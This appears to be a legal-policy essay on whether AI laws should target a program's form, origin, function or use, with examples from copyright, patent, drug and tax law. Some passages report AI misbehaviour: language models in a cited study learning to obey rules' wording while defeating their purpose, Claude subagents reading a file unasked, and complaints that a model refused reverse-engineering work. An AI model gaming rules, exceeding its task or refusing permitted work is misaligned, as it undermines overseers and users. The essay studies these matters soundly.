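Even a clear boundary can separate equivalent products. Suppose the lender must never give a score above 2. It can keep its original network and add a line of ordinary code that changes every 3 to a 2, or it can build the cap into the network. If m is the original output, an extra unit lets the network compute m − ReLU(m − 2), which turns 3 into 2 and leaves lower scores unchanged. Both products give every applicant the same score, but under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, only the first contains a model that can output 3. A rule about what models can do would therefore treat the products differently, while a rule about what systems can do would not.

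The phrase "easily modified" adds another complication, because some safeguards are harder to remove than others. Anyone with the first product's code can delete the filter. Setting one weight to zero would remove the built-in cap just as quickly in a network as small as the lender's. Removing a trained refusal from a large language model usually takes further training, so a developer who builds a safeguard into the weights may have a better argument that the system is hard to modify.

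The boundary determines which improvements count toward a compute threshold. Further training adds to a model's total, but letting the finished model reason for longer, search the web or work in a team of copies does not, even if the product becomes much more capable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers in New York. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This exclusion invites disputes when a modest model does something dangerous with powerful tools.

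The EU partly avoids the problem by applying its rules for models alongside its rules for systems. If a company puts its own general-purpose model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in the EU, the Commission counts the model as on the market too, so both sets of rules apply. If a foreign developer has clearly ruled out its model's use in the EU, whoever builds the model into a product there becomes the model's provider.

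For the Commerce letters, the boundary lies between the weights, which Anthropic kept on servers it controlled, and the service with safeguards that was foreign customers' only way to use them. The government reportedly worried that people could get past those safeguards to the model's full abilities. Better filters might have addressed that worry without changing the weights, but they would have made no difference under an export rule written for weights.

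Courts and regulators have already had to choose between targeting a model and targeting the service built on it. In a Chinese case about the app AlienChat, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added drew the material out of the model. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023 over personal data OpenAI had used for training, then allowed the service to return after OpenAI added disclosures. Those disclosures changed the service, but any personal data that training had embedded in the weights may have stayed there.

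## How copyright and patent law treat rewritten programs

Judges have been comparing rewritten programs since the 1980s, mostly in disputes between software companies. Copyright law allows a competitor to reproduce everything a program does, provided it doesn't copy the way the author wrote it, but a competitor can be liable under patent law without ever having seen the original. In both areas, courts have had to decide when a different implementation counts as the same thing, although neither body of law is meant to reduce risk.

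### Idea, expression and the Altai rewrite

US copyright law protects an author's expression of an idea, but not the idea or any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation". In a novel, expression includes the detailed plot as well as the words, since otherwise a plagiarist could escape liability by rephrasing every sentence. In software cases, judges had to work out which parts of a program, besides the text of its code, are protected in the same way.

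The leading case is *Computer Associates v. Altai*. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes, and one of its components, ADAPTER, let the program run on three operating systems. In 1984 a programmer named Claude Arney left Computer Associates for a rival, Altai, and secretly took ADAPTER's source code with him. About 30% of Altai's corresponding component, OSCAR 3.4, came from that code.

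Altai's managers apparently learned this only when Computer Associates sued in 1988. They locked Arney's copy away and kept him off the project. Eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR then rewrote the copied parts from a description of the services the component had to provide. The rewrite took about six months and produced OSCAR 3.5.

Altai accepted that it owed $364,444 for version 3.4. Computer Associates argued that version 3.5 infringed too, because its structure still resembled ADAPTER's. Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, set out a test with three steps:

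1. Abstraction: describe the original program at every level, from single instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. Filtration: at each level, remove ideas, anything that efficiency or outside constraints dictate, and anything in the public domain.
3. Comparison: see whether the second program resembles what is left.

Altai won because very little of ADAPTER was left to compare. OSCAR 3.5 contained none of ADAPTER's code, and the two programs used similar services because the operating systems required them.

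Walker also rejected a broader rule from 1986. Under that rule, a program's overall purpose, such as running a dental laboratory efficiently, was its only idea, and everything not strictly necessary to that purpose was protected expression. Because most purposes can be achieved in many ways, the rule would have let the first company to write a program own much of its design. Walker objected that a program contains more than one idea, since every subroutine has its own.

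Filtration would remove the lender's entire if-then rule, so a competitor could copy the line character for character. There are only a few sensible ways to write "output the larger score", and copyright protects neither an idea nor its expression when there is essentially only one way to express the idea.

### Copying everything a program does

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about a near-complete functional copy. SAS Institute sells statistics software, and its customers write programs in the SAS language. World Programming, a British company, built a rival product that could run those programs and give the same results. It had no access to SAS's source code, but it bought copies of a learning edition and studied how the software behaved.

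In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the copyright in a program does not protect its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files, because these are not forms of expression. The court reasoned that protecting them would let companies monopolise ideas. Under copyright law, competitors may therefore copy a program's function but not its implementation.

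A company can write a lawful equivalent of a program and still be liable for how it learned what to write. A judge in North Carolina ruled that World Programming had broken the learning edition's licence terms, and a jury found that it had obtained the software by fraud. The damages, once tripled, came to about $79 million. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a separate US copyright claim because SAS had not shown which parts of its software remained protected by copyright after the unprotectable elements were filtered out.

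### What a clean room proves

Copyright infringement also depends on a program's origin, because it requires copying. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that if someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it anew, that person would be its author. By the same logic, one of two identical programs can infringe while the other doesn't.

Direct proof of copying is rare, so US courts usually infer copying when the defendant had access to the original and the two works are substantially similar. Companies use a clean room to rule out access. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq used this method in 1982 to clone the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer.

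Good clean-room records show where the new code came from. If the second team saw only the specification, any similarity to the original code must come from the specification, the demands of the task or chance. The records don't show that the two programs behave alike, and copyright law doesn't require them to show this.

The law also does not require a clean room. The courts in the Altai case assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER while writing version 3.5, but Altai still won because the protected parts were not similar.

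### chardet

AI coding tools have made rewriting a program much less work, as the Bun port showed. In March 2026, a rewrite of chardet, a Python library downloaded more than 130 million times a month, started a public argument about these rules. Chardet guesses which encoding a text file uses. The byte 233, for example, means "é" in a common encoding for Western European languages and "й" in one for Russian, so a wrong guess garbles the text.

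Mark Pilgrim created the chardet library in 2006 by porting Mozilla's detector to Python. He released it under the LGPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, the maintainer since 2012, wanted chardet to become part of Python's standard library, but the LGPL prevented this.

In February 2026, Blanchard had Claude write a new version of the library in five days. His requirements included keeping the public interface (the commands other programs use to call the library) and basing nothing on LGPL code. He released it on March 2 as version 7.0.0, under the same name and the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions.

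The new version does not compute the same function as the old one. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports that version 7.0.0 identified 96.8% of 2,179 test files correctly, 2.3 percentage points more than version 6.0.0, and ran 41 times faster. Version 7.0.0 therefore made about 70 errors and version 6.0.0 about 120. If each file has one right answer, the two versions disagreed on at least 50 files and at most 190. Blanchard elsewhere gives version 6.0.0 an accuracy of 88%, which would make the difference larger. Version 7.0.0 also considers more encodings by default, and it accepts two old settings but ignores them. Programs can call it in the same way as the old version, which is the only sense in which it is the "drop-in replacement" that the changelog describes.

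Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He said that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). Blanchard conceded that there had been no strict separation between people who knew the old code and people writing the new. But he called a clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself", and argued that measurements could show that the new code was independent.

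Blanchard later published the measurements in full. He used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting:

| Versions compared | Match as a share of both programs | Match as a share of the smaller program |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The second row shows that the first measure can be misleading. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code but added so much new material that the old code became a small part of the whole. By either measure, version 7.0.0 has almost nothing in common with its predecessor. JPlag found three matches between them: some import statements, routine code for reading command-line options, and a list of language codes that happened to resemble an unrelated list of settings.

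Low similarity scores don't rule out copying at a higher level. Corbet (*The relicensing of chardet*, 2026) points out that a Lisp translation of chardet would also score low, although most people would say it derived from the original. The same objection applies to Blanchard's finding that none of Pilgrim's lines survive, since none would survive a translation into Lisp either.

Comparing the designs gives better evidence, because Walker's test is about structure. The old library ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score. The new one passes the file through 12 stages in turn, and each stage either determines the answer or narrows the list of candidates.

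Claude had some exposure to the old code. It could describe much of the old design from memory, with some mistakes, so it had evidently learned about chardet in training. In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard said the work had started with "no access to the old source tree", but his later log shows that Claude read old files during the project. Blanchard had asked it to read some of them, which he had mostly written himself. Two days after the detection engine was finished, Claude's subagents (helper copies working on parts of a task) read a 567-line file without being asked. Blanchard had written 510 of its lines and Pilgrim 32.

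Under Walker's approach, exposure to the old code doesn't by itself make the new code infringing. Pilgrim would have to identify protected expression that survived. Richard Fontana, who helped draft version 3 of the LGPL, wrote in March that he knew of nobody who had done so and saw no basis for requiring the LGPL for the new code. The open-source lawyer Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. She suggests that keeping the old name caused much of the trouble, but names are usually a matter for trademark law. Blanchard kept the name so that users would get the faster version automatically.

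Their view seems better supported by the published evidence, though Blanchard acknowledges that no court has ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite. A judge might also distinguish between a model that has memorised the original and a programmer who has only read it.

### ArtCraft and the Copilot ruling

In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a collection of free programs written in Rust with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, which had been available for just over two weeks. The programs are meant to replace seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop and Premiere. Thomas calls ArtCraft a clean-room reimplementation, but Guadamuz (2026) cautions in *Recreating Adobe* that nobody yet knows whether that claim is accurate, or how much of the code Claude wrote.

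Thomas was aiming to fully match Adobe's products within a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*. In early November, Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* said they still matched only partly. By then ArtCraft also offered an early word processor, a spreadsheet and a design program. Walled Culture expected lawsuits but reported none. It also cited complaints that Opus 5.5 had started refusing reverse-engineering work, and predicted that such limits would push developers towards open-weight models.

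Thomas is probably in a stronger position than Blanchard on access to source code. Adobe keeps its code secret, so Claude is less likely to have learned it, and ArtCraft's image editor relies on Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format. But the SAS case shows that Adobe could also sue over licence terms if Thomas broke any while studying its software. Walker also noted in the Altai case that a program's screen display can be copyrighted separately from its code, so an independently written program that looks too much like Photoshop could infringe even if nobody copied any of its code.

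A recent appeals ruling on AI-written code concerned a different law, a federal statute that forbids removing or altering information such as authors' names and licence terms. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, reproduced their code almost word for word without this information. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) held for the Ninth Circuit on September 16 that Copilot had not removed anything, because it generates new works that never contained the information.

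Suppose a person copies a file and deletes the author's name, and Copilot generates the same text without a name. Only the person's deletion can break this statute, although the resulting files are identical. The ruling doesn't decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright.

### Patents and the doctrine of equivalents

A clean room is no defence against a patent, because someone can infringe a patent without copying anything. Each claim in a patent defines the invention as a list of elements, and a product literally infringes the claim if it has every element. US courts also apply the doctrine of equivalents, so that a rival can't escape liability by swapping one part for an obvious substitute. Under this doctrine, a product still infringes if the substitute is not substantially different from the claimed element.

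Courts usually decide this with the function-way-result test, checking whether the substitute performs substantially the same function, in substantially the same way, to get substantially the same result. In the Supreme Court's leading case, from 1950, the patent claimed a welding material containing compounds of metals such as magnesium. The Court found that a rival infringed by using manganese, which was outside the claimed group of metals but did the same job in the same way.

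The doctrine of equivalents can also apply when software replaces hardware. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a jury could find software in a garage-door opener equivalent to the mechanical switch in the patent.

The test for patent infringement requires more than equal outputs. Suppose a patent covers finding the larger of two scores by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(y − x). A US court would probably reject this patent, because abstract ideas carried out on an ordinary computer have not been patentable since 2014. If the patent were valid, a rival who doubles the weights into one unit and halves the weight out of it would infringe, having changed almost nothing. A rival who looks the answer up in a table probably wouldn't, because a lookup gets the same result in a very different way.

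The if-then rule is harder to classify because the answer depends on how abstractly the "way" is described. The rule and the network work alike if the way is "compare the scores and keep the larger", but not if it is "add two rectified numbers". Courts face the same choice when they separate ideas from expression in copyright, and they have no theorem for choosing the right level of abstraction.

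Several limits keep the doctrine of equivalents from making the wording of patent claims meaningless. Courts must find an equivalent for each element separately, so it isn't enough that two products do the same thing overall. An inventor who narrowed a claim to obtain the patent usually can't use the doctrine to recover what they gave up. The doctrine also can't extend a claim to what was already known.

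A court that borrowed this approach for an AI law could treat a rescaled or lightly disguised neural network as a neural network. It would struggle to apply the law to the lender's table, because the table works differently. Patent claims also define each element closely, while a statute may simply name "machine learning".

### DeCSS

In the case closest to AI regulation, the law banned a program for what it did. Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and collaborators he had met online released DeCSS, which decrypted them. The studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for publishing it, under a US statute against distributing technology designed mainly to get around a lock on copyrighted works. In 2000 a judge ordered the magazine to take DeCSS down, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

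Programmers protested the ban on DeCSS by writing the program in other forms. The computer scientist David Touretzky collected many of these versions, including a description in plain English and a long series of haiku by Seth Schoen. Phil Carmody found a prime number whose binary form is a compressed copy of the source code. The protesters wanted to show that code is speech, and that no clear line separates banned code from a poem or a number.

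The appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld the ban as constitutional because the statute targeted what DeCSS could make a computer do, regardless of what it communicated to a reader. Rewriting DeCSS in another programming language, even in a clean room, would not have made it legal.

The court did not have to decide whether the haiku were illegal. Someone has to turn them back into code before they can decrypt anything, whereas standard software can turn the prime number into a working program. A ban based on function therefore has to specify how easy it must be to turn a text into a working program for the ban to cover that text. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the Sanders and Casar bill raises the same difficulty.

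The DVD statute was easier to apply in other respects, because one successful run proves that a program decrypts DVDs, while no single run can show that a credit model is fair to every applicant.

### Ownership and risk

Copyright deliberately leaves function unprotected so that competitors can write their own programs that do the same job, which gives customers more choice. The lender can rewrite its program just as easily, but replacing its network with a table to escape an AI law defeats that law's purpose, because applicants lose whatever protection the law gave them.

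A copyright owner can permit copying, and a patent owner can sell a licence, because these rights exist for the owner's benefit. But when an AI law protects loan applicants, the lender and its software supplier can't decide between themselves how much risk an applicant should bear.

Clean-room records could be useful evidence under the EU's AI Act, though they might hurt the company that kept them. Suppose one employee studies the decision tree that the lender trained on past cases and writes down "output the larger score", and a second employee, who has never seen the tree, writes a program from that note. In a copyright dispute over the tree's code, the records would help the lender because they show that the second employee didn't copy the code. Under the Act, the lender would want to show that people alone had defined the program's rules, but the same records would trace its only rule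 back to a trained model.

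## Choosing between form, origin, function and use as the legal test

Few countries have a definition of AI that reliably identifies the software a law should cover. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* compares 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions so broad that they include a pocket calculator, and another third have no definition. Some legal scholars think lawmakers should stop trying to define AI, but they disagree about what to use instead.

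### Doing without a definition of AI

Schuett argues that "AI" is the wrong term for setting a law's scope, because it covers systems with very different risks. Schuett proposes that lawmakers first identify the risk and then regulate its main causes, which may be techniques, applications or capabilities. For example, a law could name reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, because such systems sometimes exploit loopholes in the reward or cause damage that the reward does not penalize.

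Distillation, which trains one system to copy another, complicates rules based on how a system was trained. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a warehouse robot, and the robot learns to save time by knocking over boxes. The developer then trains a second robot to copy the first one's actions, which is ordinary learning from examples. The second robot knocks over boxes too, but a rule about systems built with reinforcement learning might not cover it. A rule about how developers may carry out reinforcement learning would at least cover the first robot's training.

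The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley would regulate behaviour wherever possible. A rule against unsafe driving can apply whether or not the car counts as a robot. Some laws do need to distinguish machines from people, such as those that require social media bots to identify themselves. Casey and Lemley think California defined "bot" so broadly that the term could include a person with a smartphone. They would let courts decide such cases one at a time, using a list of functional criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

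Schuett replies that this only moves the problem to judges, who would have to build up a definition over many cases. That definition would need to be as precise and understandable as one in a statute. Schuett accepts that legal tradition explains part of the disagreement, since lawyers in civil-law countries such as Germany expect statutes to define their terms, while common-law lawyers are used to judges doing it.

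In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) would leave even more to judges. He argues that legislators can't predict how technology will develop, that large companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that the general law on injuries, contracts and crime can already deal with most new harms. For example, in 1983 a Georgia court allowed a libel claim over a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". A publisher at fault for a false statement can be liable whether a person or a machine introduced the error, so the same law can apply when a chatbot falsely says someone committed a crime.

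Relying on lawsuits works best when victims can see what happened to them. Someone who has been libelled can read the libel, but a rejected loan applicant sees only the rejection, and may never learn that the lender's program treats similar people better. Duties to test programs and keep records help in such cases. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

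### Should a law name technologies?

A US statute let officials seize wagons used to carry liquor into areas where it was banned. In 1916 a federal court in Montana held that the statute did not apply to automobiles. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, point out that the court could have decided the other way if it had taken the statute's purpose to be punishing the transport of liquor. Finnegan (2024) defends reading statutes that way and wants judges to ask which functions of a technology the legislature chose to govern. A car performs the wagon's function of carrying liquor at least as well.

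Crootof and Ard add that which features matter depends on the rule. A wagon and a car both have four wheels, which may matter for a rule about axles but not for one about speed. Similarly, the lender's table and its network are alike for a rule against biased lending, but not for a rule about keeping training data.

A technology-neutral law governs an activity or its effects, regardless of the technology used. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, generally favour such laws for AI. They argue that neutral laws stay current for longer, fit the harm better, and give companies no reason to switch techniques to avoid them. As a warning, they cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, and the resulting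 crops may be just as risky.

That law is tied to origin, since the same mutation can arise in different ways and a plant's DNA doesn't always show which. The example is less clear-cut than Wang and Barocas suggest. Breeders had used radiation for decades before the EU had any such law, so many of them would have used it anyway. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice also held that the law covers newer ways of causing mutations and exempts only methods with a long safety record.

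In a 2010 article on surveillance law, the American law professor Paul Ohm argued against technology-neutral statutes because they extend police powers to each new technology without debate. He argued that a statute that names a technology eventually goes out of date, which forces legislators to reconsider it. For example, a 1986 law let police record the numbers dialled from a telephone with very little oversight by judges. In 2001 Congress reworded it to cover "routing" and "addressing" information in general, so the same weak standard now applies to email and internet traffic, which can reveal much more.

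The legal scholar Orin Kerr takes the opposite view. He defends the rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a third party, such as a bank. The Cato Institute's *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine*, a critical commentary, describes one of his main arguments: a neutral rule stops criminals from using new technology to evade the police. But in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule to detailed phone-location records, even though phone companies hold them. The Court thought the technology had changed what the rule allowed police to learn, which is close to Ohm's point.

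The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the 1986 law that covers dialled numbers, also shows the drawback of naming technologies in a law. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, explains that the Act protects electronic messages less than speech. If police illegally intercept a phone call, the Act bars the recording from court, but it doesn't bar an illegally intercepted email containing the same words. Cooper wants Congress to remove this difference and to raise the standard for recording dialled numbers.

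Ohm's argument relies on legislators noticing that a law is out of date and fixing it. Congress did this with the liquor statute, adding automobiles in 1917. But parts of the 1986 act are decades out of date, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), even though improvements with bipartisan support are ready.

Technology-neutral laws also have problems. Brad Greenberg has criticised the neutral approach of US copyright law, which is supposed to treat old and new technologies equally. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to Greenberg, accepts much of the criticism but blames some of the problems on judges who did not apply the approach faithfully.

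The choice depends a lot on who benefits when a law fails to cover something new. Ohm was worried about laws that give power to the government, where narrow wording protects the public. His argument would support narrow wording for the export powers behind the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic. In a law that protects loan applicants, narrow wording benefits the lender and leaves applicants exposed, so Ohm's argument is much weaker unless the legislature revises its laws unusually quickly.

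### What form and origin have going for them

The best reason to regulate form or origin is that officials can act before anyone gets hurt. A developer knows the technique and the training compute before there is a product to test. Wang and Barocas compare this approach with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities because waiting for an accident would be absurd.

Wang and Barocas would allow rules based on technical features only if three conditions hold: a neutral rule is impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One of their examples is requiring image generators to filter out sexual images of real people. Punishing whoever makes such an image does little for the victim once the image has spread.

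A test based on form also makes it easier for companies to tell whether a law covers them. If a law lists decision trees and neural networks, a lender can find out in an afternoon whether its software is covered. Under a law that covers programs that "pose a significant risk to applicants", the lender may need a lawyer and months of testing, and still not be sure.

A company that can rewrite its software to avoid a law may not do so. Suppose complying with the law costs a lender $40,000 a year for the five years it expects to use a credit model, or $200,000 in total. Rewriting the model so that the law no longer applies costs $30,000. If the new version is just as good, the lender saves $170,000. But if it makes slightly worse decisions that cost $50,000 a year in bad loans, rewriting costs $280,000 in total, and the lender is better off complying.

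A rule tied to form therefore works best for chatbots, which are too large to convert into a different kind of program. It is much weaker for ordinary decisions, such as those about credit, because they often depend on small scoring programs that are easier to convert.

AI is making the law easier to avoid. It reduces the work of rewriting software, as the Bun port showed, and it may also help companies find gaps in the law. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models in 72 simulated settings governed by social rules. The models learned strategies that obeyed the wording of the rules but defeated their purpose, and existing safeguards did little to stop them. A simulation can't show whether a real court would accept those strategies, but a company could at least use AI to generate many more ideas for its lawyers to consider.

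Lawmakers sometimes care about form itself. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) argues that using language models to build security software conflicts with good practice and with some duties under EU law. Ludvigsen contends that most of the language models' weaknesses would disappear if developers used symbolic AI, which is predictable because it follows explicit rules.

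Even then, a law should describe the quality it wants instead of naming a technique. A large network rewritten as if-else tests consists of explicit rules, but nobody can follow them. Ludvigsen also finds that symbolic AI has trouble meeting basic duties to keep decisions traceable. A better law might require that a trained official be able to explain a decision within an hour, given the program and the applicant's data. The lender's if-then rule would easily meet that requirement, unlike a network rewritten as a billion if-else tests.

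### What function and use get right and what they miss

A rule tied to function or use matches the harm more closely. US law already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, for example, whether the decision comes from a neural network, a lookup table or a loan officer. Schuett thinks rules based on applications are the least likely to cover harmless systems, because many risks come from the application itself. Rules based on capabilities are less selective. A rule for systems that can move physical objects would cover both factory robots and vending machines, though only the robots are likely to injure somebody.

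Regulating function is hard mainly because it requires testing. Wang and Barocas explain that testing is manageable for a model built to make one kind of prediction, because its developers can set aside some past cases with known outcomes and check how often the model gets them right. They know the task and the range of inputs, and another tester can repeat the check. A general-purpose model has no single task to test. Benchmarks are often very different from the work people give it, and its results can change with the wording of a prompt or with further training.

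Wang and Barocas are sceptical of laws like California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Such harm also depends on who uses the model and what other tools they have. Rice's theorem also means that no general test of a program's text can determine whether it could cause such harm, so regulators have to rely on samples of behaviour.

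Regulating use avoids much of this testing, but a model's use may be unknown until after its release. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every bank, school or hospital that will use it. Wang and Barocas point out that the law generally doesn't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. But a bank that bears all the legal duties may know almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

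Use is an even worse trigger for the most dangerous capabilities, because a law that starts to apply only when somebody uses a model to make a biological weapon is too late to prevent that use. Schuett suggests that laws on very advanced AI could instead target abilities that might lead to such AI, such as a system's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance. Casar's proposed ban on AI that builds better AI has a similar target.

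### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, defines the tools it covers by both use and origin. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a computer must also have helped choose the tool's inputs and how much each one counts, in order to make the tool more accurate. The law therefore does not cover a scoring rule that a manager wrote by hand, even if it gives every candidate the same score as a trained model.

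Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Two equivalent programs get the same ratio on the same candidates, so the audit tests function, even though function does not determine which tools the law covers.

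*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined how employers had responded. Student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to job candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily evading the law, because an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish, and an outsider can't tell which employers use one. If only 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean that 90% of them complied, but if 300 did, the rate would be 6%. Wright and colleagues called their study *Null Compliance* because they couldn't tell these possibilities apart.

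Some employers may also have decided that their recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. The city's rules make this easy to conclude, because a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. Other employers may have ignored the law, or published a report that the students didn't find.

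None of these explanations requires anyone to rewrite software. An employer can keep the same program and have a recruiter make the decision after seeing its score. If the recruiter nearly always follows the score, candidates get almost the same results without the audit. Rules tied to use can therefore be easy to avoid too, and Colorado's new law, which applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, may have the same problem.

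In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller reported better evidence of non-compliance. The city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This suggests that a large part of the problem was weak enforcement, which a better definition wouldn't fix.

### Closing the gaps

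Tax officials have dealt with arrangements restructured to avoid a rule for much longer than AI regulators have. The leading US case is *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory's company owned valuable shares that she wanted to sell for herself. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In September 1928 she set up a second company, had the shares moved into it, and closed it six days after creating it. She received the shares as part of a corporate "reorganization", which was taxed more lightly.

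Each step matched the wording of the tax statute, but in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against her. The Court confirmed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but it held that Congress had meant reorganisations of a business, and that Gregory's second company had no business. Congress enacted a version of this principle in 2010, which requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's economic position meaningfully apart from tax, and to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

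A similar test for AI laws would catch the lender that replaces its network with a table, because every applicant gets the same result and the lender's only reason for the change is to escape the law. But a lender that switches to a decision tree so that its staff can read it has a real purpose, as Bun's developers did when they rewrote Bun to stop crashes. Exact equivalence makes avoidance easier, but it also helps the regulator prove that only the form has changed.

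The test would not catch a lender that uses a table from the start, since there would be no switch to disregard. Courts that look past form also make the law less predictable. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled on Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television over the internet. Copyright owners control "public" performances, so Aereo gave each customer a separate tiny antenna and copy of each programme. The Court held six to three that Aereo was infringing anyway, largely because it was so similar to cable television. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the majority had not explained how much similarity is enough, which would leave other companies guessing.

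Congress tried to write such a test into US drug law in 1986, when it passed the Federal Analogue Act after chemists began making small changes to banned drugs. Most courts read the act to cover a substance meant for human consumption if its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a seriously restricted drug and either its effects are similar or stronger or the seller claims they are. Experts often disagree about whether two structures are similar enough. For that reason, a federal judge in Colorado found in 1992 that the act was too vague to apply to one drug.

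An AI law modelled on this act would work much like the patent doctrine of equivalents, and would probably fail to cover the lender's table for the same reason. Removing the requirement of similar structure would fix this, but the law would then depend on function, which has to be established by testing.

Governments can also keep a list of covered techniques or products and update it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have let it amend the annex of techniques without a new law. Updating takes time, though, and companies can redesign their products in the meantime. When the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, one of the limits was on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia soon offered a version that exchanged data more slowly and was legal to export. A year later, the government dropped that limit and set new ones based on processing power,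 which covered Nvidia's new version. Wang and Barocas recommend planning for such changes from the beginning, and being ready to replace a measure that no longer works instead of only adjusting its threshold.

An anti-circumvention clause forbids people from arranging their affairs to stay outside a law. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, and it is a crime to split a larger sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans large platforms from dividing their services to stay below its size thresholds. A clause like this could stop a developer from dividing one training run between two subsidiaries to stay under a compute limit. But the regulator has to prove the company's motive, and most companies can find some technical reason for rewriting their code. Emails and planning documents would probably be better evidence of motive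 than the code.

Lawmakers can also combine tests. Schuett's example is a law on facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with supervised learning, meaning training on examples labelled with correct answers. Combining tests targets the risk more precisely, but it also makes the law easier to avoid, because the law doesn't cover a system that fails any one condition. A police force could avoid this law by using a facial recognition system built without supervised learning.

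A safer arrangement is to base the law's coverage on use, and the specific duties on form and origin. The law would then cover all four versions of the lender's program, because all of them are used to decide on credit. The lender would have to keep records of the data if it trained the program, record the reasons for the rules if a person wrote them, and test the results more often if nobody could follow the program's steps. A lender that disguised its program's form or origin might escape one duty but not the rest.

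Without any of these additions, the four kinds of rule compare roughly as follows:

| Rule tied to | Certainty for companies | Cost of checking | Ease of avoidance | Fit to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | High while the named techniques are current | Low with readable code, high if someone has obfuscated it | Easy for small programs, very hard for chatbots | Poor, unless the concern is the form itself, such as whether people can follow the program |
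| Origin | High for a simple training history, low for copied or retyped programs | Low with honest records, often impossible from the file alone | Fairly easy through distillation or missing records | Useful as an early warning for large models, poor for individual decisions |
| Function | Low until someone has tested the system | High, and never complete for general-purpose models | Impossible by exact rewriting, possible by staying just below a threshold or passing known tests | Good if the tests measure the harm |
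| Use | High for clear cases such as credit, low where people share the decision | Moderate, but mostly after deployment | Easy if a token human review is enough, otherwise hard | Good for known uses, poor for unforeseen or catastrophic ones |
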